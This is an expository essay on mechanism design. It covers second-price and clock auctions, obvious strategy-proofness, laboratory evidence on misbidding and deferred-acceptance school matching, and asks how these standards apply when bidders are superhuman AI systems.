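# Obvious strategy-proofness and non-obvious manipulability when the bidders are superhuman AI systems

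## Mechanisms, dominant strategies and superhuman bidders

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for dividing goods, jobs, school places and money among people who want different things. A *mechanism* is a set of such rules that turns participants' reports or moves into an allocation and, where there is money, payments. Examples include auctions, the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs, and the procedures cities use to assign children to public schools. In all of these, the best allocation depends on things only the participants know, such as how much a bidder would pay or which school a family likes best, and a participant may do better by lying about them.

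Economists have mostly looked for rules under which participants gain nothing by lying. More recently they have also asked whether participants can tell when lying would benefit them, which led to two standards. Obvious strategy-proofness, introduced in 2017 and explained in Shengwu Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), requires roughly that honest play be visibly the best choice. Non-obvious manipulability, which grew out of work by Troyan and Morrill in 2020, allows lies that benefit a participant as long as someone with limited reasoning would not notice them. Li, Troyan and Morrill all had a fallible reasoner in mind, but software that bids for its owner may not be fallible in the same way.

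### One item and two bidders

Suppose Ann and Bo both want a painting. The most Ann would pay is 40 dollars. This is her *private value*, which only she knows. Her *report* is the bid she submits, which need not be 40. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. The table shows Ann's gain in dollars (her value minus the price if she wins, zero if she loses) for three possible bids.

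| Bo's bid | Second-price, Ann bids 30 | Second-price, Ann bids 40 | Second-price, Ann bids 50 | First-price, Ann bids 30 | First-price, Ann bids 40 | First-price, Ann bids 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 35 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second-price rule, the bid of 40 does at least as well as the other two in every row. *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (Varian 1995) gives the general argument. If Ann wins, she gains 40 minus Bo's bid, so her own bid affects only whether she wins. She wants to win exactly when Bo's bid is below 40, and a bid of 40 wins in exactly those cases. Raising her bid to 50 changes the outcome only when Bo bids between 40 and 50, and then she wins at a loss. Lowering it to 30 changes the outcome only when Bo bids between 30 and 40,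 and then she misses a profitable purchase.

Economists call such a strategy *dominant*, meaning that it is a best reply whatever the others do. The argument for 40 doesn't depend on what Ann thinks of Bo, and 40 would still be right if he were a fool, a genius or bidding at random. A *profitable manipulation* is a false report that gives a participant a better outcome than the truth for at least one set of reports by the others. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if it has no profitable manipulation, which makes telling the truth dominant for everybody.

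The first-price column for a bid of 40 is all zeros because if Ann bids her value, she either loses or pays what the painting is worth to her. To gain anything, she has to bid less, and how much less depends on what she expects Bo to bid. If she thinks his bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, a bid of b wins with probability b/100 and her expected gain is (40 − b) × b/100, which is largest at b = 20. If she thinks his bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 30, her best bid is 30.

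A bidder who misjudges a rival's value can also lose the item to someone who values it less. In an example of Varian's, one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 2, but the second believes the first values it at only 1/2 and so bids just above 1/2. The first bidder then wins with any higher bid.

### Honesty that depends on beliefs

A variant of the first-price auction makes honest reporting optimal under certain conditions by having the auctioneer shade the bids. Ann and Bo report their values, and the bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. Suppose that each value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, and that Bo reports honestly. If Ann's value is 40 and she reports r, she wins with probability r/100 and pays r/2 when she wins. Her expected gain is (40 − r/2) × r/100, which is highest when she reports her true value, r = 40. A mechanism with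 this property is *Bayesian incentive-compatible*, meaning that truthful reporting maximises a bidder's expected payoff when the others are truthful and beliefs about their values are correct.

The rule is not strategy-proof. If Bo reports 10, Ann pays 20 dollars if she reports honestly but would pay only 5.50 if she reported 11. She cannot gain from this on average, because she does not know when Bo will report 10. But if she learns that Bo's value is below 20, honesty is no longer her best strategy, because she can report 20, win for certain and pay 10 dollars instead of 20.

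Strategy-proofness doesn't depend on what bidders believe, but Bayesian incentive compatibility does. Ann's beliefs must match the distribution the designer used to build the payment rule. She must also expect Bo to be honest, which is reasonable only if Bo's beliefs are right too. Li illustrates this kind of regress with a double auction, in which a buyer and a seller name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is high enough. The seller's best offer depends on what the buyer will offer, which depends on what the buyer believes about the seller's costs and about the seller's beliefs about the buyer, and so on. Li doubts that inexperienced people would find the equilibrium from first principles.

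Even this looser standard cannot always be met. When one buyer and one seller have independent private values with overlapping ranges, no Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade between them while keeping both willing to take part and needing no outside subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in 1983, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) restates the theorem.

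### Matching without money

Public schools do not sell places, so a school district must assign them using rankings. Each family submits a ranked list of schools, and each school has a priority order over the children. In *Allocating Students to Schools*, Che, Grenet and He (2025) give siblings at the school, distance from home and test scores as typical grounds for priority.

Under the *Boston mechanism*, every student first applies to the top school on their list, and each school permanently fills its seats from those applicants in priority order. In each later round, students without a seat apply to the next school on their list for any seats that remain. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) contains an example in which a student named Banu honestly ranks school X first, fails to get in, and ends up at Z, her last choice. She would have gotten a seat at Y if she had ranked it first, because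 Y had room for her only in the first round.

*Deferred acceptance* (DA), which Gale and Shapley published in 1962, uses the same rounds, except that acceptances stay provisional until the end. A school holds the highest-priority applicants it has had so far and rejects one of them if a student with higher priority applies later. Banu now loses nothing by trying X first, since her priority at Y counts for as much in the second round as in the first. An honest list is a dominant strategy for every student. *Multi-District School Choice* (2024) credits this result to Dubins and Freedman and to Roth in the early 1980s.

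The result applies only to the side that proposes. The American medical clearinghouse once ran a version in which the hospitals proposed, and its administrators told applicants that it was in their interest to be honest. Li points out that this was false, but thinks it was a mistake rather than a deception.

### Misplay under strategy-proof rules

In laboratory auctions, people often don't bid truthfully even when doing so is a dominant strategy. The classic test is a 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, which Li describes. They gave each subject a dollar value for an imaginary prize and paid the winner the difference between that value and the price, so that, unlike in a real auction, they could see who was bidding truthfully. Some subjects played thirty second-price sealed-bid auctions. Others played thirty ascending clock auctions, in which the price climbs and each bidder decides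 at each step whether to stay or leave, until one is left. In theory the two formats are equivalent, because the price at which a bidder plans to leave serves as a sealed bid. The final price matched the theoretical prediction, the second-highest value, in 76 percent of the clock auctions but at most 20 percent of the sealed-bid auctions, and the difference remained after thirty rounds.

These mistakes also occur when the stakes are high. In the medical clearinghouse, applicants now propose and honesty is optimal for all practical purposes, yet 17 percent of applicants in one survey said they had submitted an untruthful list. Li notes that some university applicants in Hungary and Israel have ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one.

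The usual explanation is a failure of *contingent reasoning*, which means comparing two choices case by case, holding fixed what the others do in each case. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) gives a small example of a second-price auction in which a bidder values an object at 3.50 dollars. Each bidder names a whole number of dollars, at most 7, and nobody gets the object if the top bid is tied. The dominant bid is 4. To see that it beats 7, the bidder has to notice that the two bids give different results only when the highest rival bid is 4, 5 or 6, and that bidding 7 then wins at a loss. A person who doesn't separate the cases sees instead that 7 wins more often, and sometimes at a low price.

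Knowing a mechanism's rules well enough to work out an outcome does not seem to be enough to see that honesty is optimal. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024), 542 people each competed with three computerised players for four prizes under deferred acceptance. Of the group taught the procedure in its traditional form, 76 percent then computed the outcome of a new example correctly on the first attempt. On a test of whether they understood that honesty was optimal, the same group averaged 56 percent, against 54 percent for people who had been taught almost nothing about the procedure. Across the five versions of the instructions, participants ranked the prizes in their true order between 48 and 59 percent of the time. However, those who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent on the test mostly ranked honestly in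 80 to 100 percent of rounds.

Zhang doubts that difficulty with contingent reasoning fully explains why people misbid. A Sudoku puzzle has no other players, and so only one case to consider, but it is still hard because the solver has to search among a great many ways to fill the grid. In an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising clock apply it for them. The game was still a second-price auction with the same cases to consider, but this display alone removed about half of the difference in misbidding between the sealed-bid auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Zhang suggests that the clock draws attention to the comparison between one bid and the next one up, though learning from feedback could also explain the result. The cause of human misbidding is therefore unsettled, but the experiments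 do show that people can behave very differently under two rules that are equally strategy-proof in theory. This is why designers began to write participants' limits into their definitions.

### The superhuman bidder

A *superhuman bidder* does not have these limits. It can compute the outcome of any report against any reports of the others, and its expected payoff under given beliefs, but it does not know the others' private values. It can easily handle long lists of cases and search through its own options, so it does not matter here whether Zhang or the usual diagnosis is right. In the second-price auction it has, in effect, Ann's table with a row for every possible bid by Bo and a column for every possible bid of its own, and it bids 40. In the first-price auction the full table does not determine its best bid, because that depends on what Bo bids. Given a belief about Bo's bid, it can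 find the exact best reply to that belief, but if the belief is wrong, the bid may be wrong too. Varian's second bidder could therefore lose the item without making any arithmetic errors.

The idea of such a participant predates the present wave of AI. Varian remarked in 1995 that critics rightly fault game theory for its "hyper-rational" picture of people, but that the picture might suit software agents. He also saw a weakness peculiar to these agents. A bidding program has to carry its owner's maximum price, and a seller who learns it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that leaves the owner no gain from the trade. The definition above sets such leaks aside. *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) named this kind of participant *machina economicus* and suggested that theories of ideal market rules might fit artificial agents better than human ones, if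 AI research came close enough to producing rational agents.

A bidder that computes every outcome of every mechanism exactly is a strong idealisation, and no existing system matches it. In the American spectrum auction of 2017, which bought broadcast rights back from television stations, checking whether a given set of stations could stay on the air meant solving a graph-colouring problem with up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million edges. Li observes that most bidders had far too little computing power to verify what the auctioneer's algorithms were doing. Experiments are needed to show how closely today's language models approach the ideal, even in small auctions. The idealisation is useful as a limiting case, because if a bidder with unlimited reasoning and no inside information cannot gain by lying, neither can a weaker bidder with the same information, though it may still lie by mistake.

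A designer who wants to account for participants' limited reasoning can choose a standard stricter or looser than strategy-proofness. Obvious strategy-proofness is stricter. Li notes that every mechanism that meets it is strategy-proof, and the extra requirement is meant to let participants see this for themselves. Non-obvious manipulability is looser, and allows rules under which some lies are profitable, on the expectation that participants will overlook them. There is no reason to expect the two standards to offer the same guarantees when bidders overlook nothing. Under an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, a superhuman bidder still has a dominant strategy, though it needs no help recognising it. If a mechanism is only non-obviously manipulable, a bidder that can find every profitable lie removes the reason for tolerating those lies.

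## Obvious strategy-proofness

To prove that her honest bid was best in the second-price auction, Ann had to go through Bo's possible bids range by range. Many people never work through that proof, yet they bid much more accurately in a clock auction, where the same strategy is dominant. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a definition that distinguishes the two formats. It compares the worst result of honest play with the best result of a deviation, which a participant can do without comparing the two strategies case by case.

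### The definition

Li treats a mechanism as a game in which moves come in a certain order. A *strategy* is a complete plan that covers every point at which a participant might have to move. Take an honest strategy S and some alternative S′. An *earliest point of departure* is a point that the participant could reach under either plan and at which the two plans first call for different actions. S is *obviously dominant* if, for every alternative S′ and every earliest point of departure,

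sup u(h, S′, R, c) ≤ inf u(h, S, R, c).

Here u is the participant's payoff, R is the others' strategies, and c is any chance moves, such as a tie-breaking lottery. The history h is what has happened in the game so far. She may know only part of it, so h ranges over every history that looks the same to her at that point. As h, R and c vary, the left side (the supremum) is the highest payoff the deviation could bring, and the right side (the infimum) is the lowest payoff honest play could bring. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* (OSP) if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever her preferences.

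Ordinary dominance also compares S with S′, but it holds R fixed, so honest play must do at least as well as the deviation against each R. Li's inequality lets R differ between the two sides and compares the worst outcome of honest play with the best outcome of the deviation. If honest play does at least as well in that comparison, it also does at least as well when both face the same R. Every OSP mechanism is therefore strategy-proof.

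Li also treats chance the same way as rivals. Suppose a computer replaced Bo in the first-price auction and drew its bid at random from 0 to 100. Ann's expected gain would be highest at a bid of 20. With no other person in the game, bidding 20 would be a dominant strategy under the ordinary definition, which averages over chance. It would not be obviously dominant, because a bid of 20 may lose and a bid of 21 may win.

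### A value of 10 dollars in two auctions

Consider a bidder in a sealed-bid second-price auction who values a painting at 10 dollars. All strategies diverge at the same point, when the bidder submits a number. A bid of 10 yields nothing if a rival bids 15, while a bid of 12 yields a gain of 10 dollars if the rivals all bid zero, because the bidder then gets the painting for free. The best outcome from bidding 12 is better than the worst outcome from bidding 10, so the honest bid is not obviously dominant. The same is true when the alternative is a bid of 5, which could also win for free. The bid of 10 would have won for free against the same rivals, but a person has to compare the bids case by case to notice that.

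Now suppose a clock shows prices of 4, 8, 12 and so on. At each price, the remaining bidders choose whether to stay or leave, and if only one stays, that bidder wins at that price. The honest plan is to stay at 4 and 8 and leave at 12.

| Point of departure | Honest play | Its worst payoff | Deviation | Its best payoff | Inequality holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | Bid 10 | 0 | Bid 12 | 10 | No |
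| Clock at 8 | Stay, then leave at 12 | 0 | Leave now | 0 | Yes |
| Clock at 12 | Leave now | 0 | Stay | 0 | Yes |

For a bidder who values the painting at 10 dollars, leaving at a price of 8 yields zero. If she stays, she may win the painting at a gain of 2 dollars, and otherwise she leaves at 12 with no loss. At a price of 12, leaving again yields zero. If she stays, she may win at a loss of 2 dollars or more, and at best she leaves later without winning. The same reasoning applies at every price below or above 10, so honest play is obviously dominant.

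A planned exit price in a clock auction works just like a sealed bid in a second-price auction, so the two auctions are equivalent under ordinary dominance. OSP also depends on the order in which people decide and on what they know at the time. The revelation principle, which lets a theorist replace any mechanism with one in which participants simply report their values, therefore doesn't hold for OSP. If a designer replaces a clock with sealed reports, honesty is still dominant but no longer obviously dominant.

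### Games that look the same

Li's definition also describes what a participant with a particular limitation can work out. Suppose she ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and D. She chooses L or R, and a rival chooses l or r.

| | If the rival plays l | If the rival plays r |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | L gives A, R gives B | L gives C, R gives D |
| Game 2 | L gives A, R gives D | L gives C, R gives B |

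L is dominant in Game 1 but not in Game 2, where R is better when the rival plays r. But in both games, L can lead to A or C, and R can lead to B or D. Someone who knows only these lists of possible outcomes, and not which outcomes result from the same move by the rival, cannot tell the games apart, so she can't see that L is dominant in Game 1.

Li defines a participant's *experience* as the decision points she has reached and the actions she took at them, in order. Two games are *indistinguishable* to her if her decision points and actions in one correspond one to one with those in the other, so that the same experiences can occur in both and lead to the same outcomes. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant in a game exactly when its counterpart is weakly dominant (at least as good as every alternative, whatever the others do) in every game she cannot distinguish from the original.

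One direction of the proof constructs a rigged game. In the sealed-bid auction, the inequality fails for bids of 10 and 12, so in the rigged game the bidder loses if she bids 10 and gets the painting for free if she bids 12. A chance move at the start occasionally runs the ordinary auction instead, which keeps the possible outcomes of each bid unchanged. The bidder cannot distinguish this game from a second-price auction, yet she does better by bidding 12. For the other direction, suppose that honest play is not dominant in some lookalike game, so some deviation does better against some behaviour by the rivals. Both payoffs can also occur in the original game after the corresponding point of departure, so the inequality fails there as well.

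A real bidder could mistake a second-price auction for a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid. In both formats, she submits a number and either wins at a price no higher than that number or pays nothing. If her value is 10 and her rivals bid 11 and 4, a bid of 12 wins the third-price auction at a price of 4, while a bid of 10 loses, so overbidding would be sensible in the auction she thinks she is in. A strategy is obviously dominant if it remains a best reply under every confusion of this kind.

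Most behavioural theories of games assume that people understand the rules but misjudge one another. Those theories generally predict no mistakes under a strategy-proof mechanism, since a dominant strategy is right however the others behave. In Li's theory, by contrast, people make mistakes about the rules themselves. In a second theorem, Li derives the same set of mechanisms from a different problem, in which an auctioneer can't make every promise binding.

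### How far ahead a participant must plan

The participant in Li's definition can't compare two choices case by case, but she can plan all of her own future moves. Suppose White can always force a win in chess. Any winning strategy is then obviously dominant, since its worst outcome is a win and no deviation can improve on that. Yet nobody would call the right moves in chess obvious. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, use this example to motivate a family of standards that differ in how many of her own future moves a participant can plan.

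At each turn, the participant plans her current move and her next k moves. The worst outcome of the planned current move must be at least as good as the best outcome of any other move available now. To find the worst outcome, she assumes she will follow her plan for the next k moves, but that anything may happen after that, including her own mistakes.

| Moves she can plan ahead | Name of the standard | Example that meets it |
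|---|---|---|
| All of them | Obvious strategy-proofness | Chess, for White, if White can force a win |
| One | One-step simplicity | Ascending clock auction |
| None | Strong obvious strategy-proofness | An offer to sell at a fixed price |

If the bidder who values the painting at 10 dollars can plan one move ahead when the clock is at 4, she can decide to stay now and leave at 8. The worst result of that plan is zero, the same as leaving immediately, so staying is safe. If she can't plan ahead at all, she can't be sure she will leave in time. She might stay until the price reaches 20 and lose 10 dollars, so staying fails the test. Leaving also fails, because staying might win her the painting at 4 dollars. This problem doesn't arise when a seller offers the painting at a fixed price of 7 dollars, because buying yields 3 dollars, refusing yields nothing, and there are no later moves to get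 wrong.

The one-step bidder's plan is peculiar, because when the price reaches 8 she will make a new plan to stay for one more step instead of leaving as planned. Pycia and Troyan do not regard this as irrational, since the plan to leave at 8 can serve as her reason for thinking it safe to stay at 4.

Any mechanism that meets one of these standards also meets the standards with longer planning horizons. But requiring a shorter horizon can restrict the designer. An ascending auction can find the bidder who values an object most, and bidders need only one step of foresight. Mechanisms that require no foresight resemble posted prices, which can't in general discover who values the object most. For single-object auctions and similar problems with money, Pycia and Troyan prove that a designer loses nothing by requiring one-step simplicity instead of OSP. Without money, the two requirements can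 differ. They show that OSP mechanisms then take the form of what they call *millipede games*, in which a player on her turn can take a guaranteed outcome or sometimes pass in the hope of a better one later. In some of these games, a player must look many moves ahead to know that passing is right.

Li's paper acknowledges that a multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy however hard the questions are, because each question has a fixed correct answer. It also acknowledges that the definition does not explain how someone finds the right strategy in a long game, though Li suggests that a designer can point it out.

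### Li's experiments

Earlier laboratory comparisons of clock and sealed-bid auctions were small. Bidders in the same group influence one another over repeated auctions, so each group counts as a single observation, and the 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin had only two groups in each format. In August 2015, Li ran a larger experiment at Ohio State University with 144 students in 36 groups of four. Half of the groups played ten sealed-bid second-price auctions and half played ten clock auctions. A bidder's value for the prize was the sum of a number common to the group, between 10 and 110 dollars, and a private number between 0 and 20 dollars. Each bidder saw only the sum. The instructions gave no advice on how to bid, and everyone saw the bids after each auction.

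The groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, to check whether the clock had an advantage only because people already knew ascending auctions. In each round, the computer drew an amount X between 0 and 3 dollars and kept it hidden until the end. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if their bid beat the second-highest bid by more than X, and the winner paid the second-highest bid plus X. In the clock version, the price rose by a further X after only one bidder remained, and that bidder won only by staying in until it stopped. Honest play is dominant in both versions, but it is obviously dominant only in the clock version.

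In the last part, Li kept the same groups of four and randomly assigned each group to one of two versions of *random serial dictatorship*, in which participants choose in a random order. Each group played ten rounds, dividing four cash prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. In one version, all four submitted ranked lists, and the computer gave each person in turn the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other, each person saw the remaining prizes on her turn and took one. The version with lists is strategy-proof but not OSP, because a person who ranks the prizes honestly may get her third-best, while one who swaps her top two may get her second-best. The other version is OSP because each person chooses directly from the prizes still available.

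For the auctions, the table gives the average absolute difference between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid honestly. For the serial dictatorships, it gives the share of games that did not end in the allocation honest play would have produced.

| Mechanism | Rounds | Strategy-proof but not OSP | OSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
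| Standard auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with hidden X | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with hidden X | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Serial dictatorship | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Serial dictatorship | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

All six differences are statistically significant and large relative to the stakes. The winner of a standard auction could expect a profit of about 4 dollars if everyone bid honestly, and the average error in the sealed-bid auctions was larger than that. Overall, 29 percent of the submitted lists contained a mistake, most often a swap of the best and second-best prizes.

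In February 2017, Li repeated the serial dictatorship with 404 new subjects, who played a single round for stakes twelve times as high. The allocation was wrong in 40 percent of games with lists and 8 percent of games with sequential choice. Incorrect lists cost the subjects who submitted them an average of $2.30. The OSP version of each mechanism produced better play, but the versions also differed in other ways, so these results don't show that obviousness was the reason. Li called them preliminary evidence for obvious dominance as a measure of difficulty.

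### Separating the clock from the bidding

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed-bid auction, bidders watch the price rise, see when rivals drop out, and decide while the price is rising instead of beforehand. Only the third difference, live bidding, makes honesty obviously dominant. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, separated the three differences by adding new auction formats to Li's two.

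| Format | When bidders decide | What they watch | OSP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | Beforehand | Nothing | No |
| Replayed clock | Beforehand | Rising price | No |
| Replayed clock with drop-outs | Beforehand | Rising price and rivals leaving | No |
| Live clock | As the price rises | Rising price | Yes |
| Live clock with drop-outs | As the price rises | Rising price and rivals leaving | Yes |

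In the replayed formats, the computer used each sealed bid as an automatic exit price and ran the clock while the bidders watched. Between 66 and 72 people played each format in a Berlin laboratory in late 2017, with the same randomly drawn values and the same screens as in Li's experiment. In the two formats Li had used, behaviour closely matched the earlier results.

After the first three rounds, the replayed clock accounted for about half of the total improvement from sealed bids to the live clock with drop-outs. Letting people bid live added only 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Showing live bidders when their rivals left added the rest, almost 40 percent. In theory, this information should make no difference, because a bidder learns nothing from a rival's exit about what the prize is worth to her.

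The 12 percent figure depends on the order of the steps. If drop-outs are visible from the start, live bidding contributes roughly a quarter of the total, by subtraction, and its effect in that comparison was significant. Live bidding may therefore have a real effect that depends on seeing rivals leave. Li's theory does not predict this dependence, since both live formats are equally OSP.

The first round was more favourable to the theory. Average errors were between 6 and 10 euros in the two live formats and between 12 and 15 euros in the three sealed-bid formats, mostly because people bid too little. But bidders who had watched a replay were more accurate in the second round than live bidders had been in the first. People in the replayed formats first see a clock after they have bid, so their learning starts a round late. Without information about drop-outs, this delay was enough to explain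 the remaining advantage of live bidding. Live bidding also had no first-round advantage in the hidden-X auctions, although the subjects had already played ten ordinary auctions by then.

Bidders overbid mainly in the plain sealed-bid format, where eventually about 40 percent of bids were more than one euro above the bidder's value, compared with less than 20 percent in each of the other formats. Incentives may be part of the reason. A sealed bid slightly above the bidder's value is unlikely to lose money, because it changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid falls between the value and the bid. Once a live clock has passed the bidder's value, staying in for each further step carries a much higher chance of winning at a loss. A bidder can respond to that risk without understanding that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

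Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that the difference between the two standard auctions gives "rather limited support for the theory of obviousness". In a short summary of the work, *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, they go further and argue that people don't look for dominant strategies at all. They think people discover the right bid through feedback, and that how a mechanism presents the feedback strongly affects how fast they learn.

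### Comparing a bid with the next one up

In a preliminary paper dated October 2026, Zhang offers another explanation for the success of the clock. Zhang's bidder values an object at 3.50 dollars, bids in whole dollars and wins nothing in a tie. Comparing her best bid, 4, with a bid of 7 involves three cases, but comparing it with a neighbouring bid involves only one. Bids of 3 and 4 give different results only if the highest rival bid is 3, and then the bid of 4 wins and gains 50 cents. Bids of 4 and 5 give different results only if the highest rival bid is 4, and then the bid of 5 wins and loses 50 cents.

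Raising a bid from b to b + 1 changes the bidder's payoff only if the highest rival bid is b, and then by her value minus b. This is a gain if b is below her value and a loss if b is above it. A bidder who keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid therefore arrives at 4 from any starting point. Zhang calls a mechanism *local improvement solvable* if such a sequence of steps always ends at a dominant strategy. Which strategies count as neighbours depends on the mechanism. Zhang counts two ranked lists as neighbours if they differ by a swap of two adjacent entries. The most common mistake in Li's serial dictatorship was one such swap away from an honest list.

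This property can hold without OSP. In one of Zhang's games, two players each choose a number, and each receives her own number plus a multiple of the other player's. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 10 and the multiple is 20. Choosing 10 is best whatever the other player does, because each extra unit adds one to a player's own payoff. But 10 is not obviously dominant, because choosing it could yield as little as 10, while choosing 0 could yield as much as 200. Zhang proves that no strategy-proof version of this game with the same outcomes is OSP, so changing the order of moves doesn't help.

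Bidders in a sealed-bid auction can compare neighbouring bids one step at a time, but they may not notice that they can. On a live clock, they make exactly this comparison when they decide whether to stay for one more step. A replayed clock also moves through the bids one at a time, so Zhang's explanation predicts that a replay will help, whereas OSP by itself predicts no difference between a replay and an ordinary sealed-bid auction.

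Zhang developed this explanation after the Berlin results were known, and those results can't distinguish it from the view that people learn from watching their bids play out. The explanation also lacks a formal measure of how noticeable a comparison is. It doesn't show why seeing rivals leave should help so much, or why people in sealed-bid auctions tend to bid too high instead of too low. Zhang plans a further experiment.

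### OSP as an account of human behaviour

The Berlin study left out serial dictatorship, where Li had found the largest differences. The best evidence there comes from an experiment by Bó and Hakimov, which Zhang describes. It included *pick-an-object* mechanisms, in which a participant chooses one object from a menu and must choose again from a smaller menu if someone with a better claim takes it. Because participants can lose the object they chose, these mechanisms are not OSP, but they let people make one simple choice at a time. The experiment also covered *top trading cycles*, in which participants with priority for different objects trade those priorities. The table gives the share of participants who played honestly. Top trading cycles has an OSP version only under some priority orders, and the table's figures for it come from one of those orders.

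| Rule | Submitting a list | Pick-an-object | OSP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles | 56% | 67% | 77% |

For serial dictatorship, switching from lists to menus did not significantly change the rate of honest play, while the OSP version raised it to nearly 100 percent. The simplicity of menus alone hardly explains that. For top trading cycles, menus without OSP achieved about half of the total gain in honest play. However, people received no better objects under the OSP versions than under pick-an-object, so many of the extra mistakes under pick-an-object were probably harmless.

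Even the serial dictatorship result only partly supports Li's definition. A person who takes the best remaining prize makes one final choice, which also satisfies the strictest of Pycia and Troyan's standards, so the result does not show that people can handle OSP mechanisms that require longer plans. Zhang cites a 2026 experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez in which participants divided a fixed quantity under an OSP procedure, repeatedly deciding whether to stop or let their share change by one more unit. The procedure reached the correct division no more often than asking people directly for their preferred amounts, apparently because small mistakes accumulated over many steps.

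OSP has been better at predicting which of two formats people will play well than at explaining why. In each of Li's three comparisons, people played more accurately in the OSP version. But they also improve when they submit sealed bids and watch a clock replay them, even though the replay does not make the dominant strategy obviously dominant. They can also still make mistakes in an OSP procedure with many steps. The inability to compare cases may cause some of these errors, but the experiments also point to slow learning, poor feedback and the difficulty of planning ahead. For an ordinary auction with inexperienced bidders, a replayed clock may give much of the benefit without requiring everyone to be present while the price rises.

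## What obvious strategy-proofness costs and still provides

Li's obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) implies strategy-proofness, so a superhuman bidder acting alone cannot gain by lying in an OSP mechanism. Such a bidder may no longer need OSP's extra requirement that honest play be easy to recognize as best. But rewording the rules can mislead even capable language models, so this requirement may still help today's systems.

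Requiring obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) sacrifices almost nothing when a seller has one painting. An ascending clock auction can replace sealed bids with essentially the same result, and a program needs little computation to bid in it. In some other settings, no OSP mechanism produces the outcome the designer wants, so requiring OSP means accepting a worse one.

### School places

A matching of students to schools is *stable* if no student prefers a school that has an empty seat or has given a seat to someone with lower priority. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching, and it is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for the students, so it is the only stable rule that could have an OSP version. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, prove that in general it has none, even if the clearinghouse asks students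 questions one at a time, as a clock auction does with bidders.

The argument needs only three students and three schools with one seat each. School X ranks the students Ada, Ben, Cleo. School Y ranks them Ben, Cleo, Ada, and school Z ranks them Cleo, Ada, Ben. Everyone knows these priorities and knows that each student has one of two preference lists.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z |
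| List 2 | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y |

Whatever the order of questions, some student must be the first to reveal which list is hers. The example looks the same from each student's position, so let that student be Ada, and let her true list be List 2, with Y at the top. If she answers honestly, and Ben has List 2 and Cleo has List 1, then Cleo takes Y, where she has priority over Ada, and Ada gets X, her second choice. If Ada instead claims List 1, and Ben has List 1 and Cleo has List 2, then Ben beats Cleo to X, Cleo displaces Ada from Z, and Ada gets Y, her first choice. The best possible result of lying is better than the worst possible result of honesty, so the mechanism is not OSP.

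The lie gains Ada nothing, because an honest answer would also have got her into Y against those same lists. A superhuman participant sees this immediately, but someone who can't compare the two answers case by case does not. Reordering the questions can't help Ada, because she answers before learning anything about the others.

A mechanism that fails to be OSP with two possible lists per student also fails when all lists are possible, because Li proves that an OSP mechanism stays OSP when the designer rules out some preferences. The result also holds in larger markets if some three schools rank some three students in this pattern, which is almost certain when priorities are random and the market is large.

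Priorities without cycles are an exception. A cycle exists if one school ranks Ada above Ben and Ben above Cleo, while another ranks Cleo above Ada. Without cycles, at most two of the remaining students are ranked first by some school at any stage. If there is only one, she picks freely. If there are two, each comes first at some schools and second at the rest. The clearinghouse asks each of them whether her favourite school is one where she comes first, and if so she gets it. If both say no, each wants a school where the other comes first, so both can have their favourites. A student risks nothing by answering honestly, because she keeps her claim on the schools where she comes first until she takes a seat.

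Acyclic priorities are sufficient but not necessary for a stable mechanism to be OSP. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski give an example of priorities with a cycle that still allow a stable OSP mechanism, and their paper left open exactly which priorities do. If every school in a city ranks applicants by the same exam score, the priorities have no cycles. Sibling and neighborhood priorities differ from school to school and can easily create them. A city whose priorities have cycles may have to choose between stability and OSP. If its applicants all had superhuman advisers, giving up stability for OSP would not improve their individual incentives.

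### Votes and auctions of several goods

The restriction can be severe in voting. Suppose a committee must choose a tax rate, and each member has an ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. Choosing the median of the reported ideals is strategy-proof. It is not OSP, because everyone else may name the first speaker's least favorite rate if she is honest and her ideal rate if she lies.

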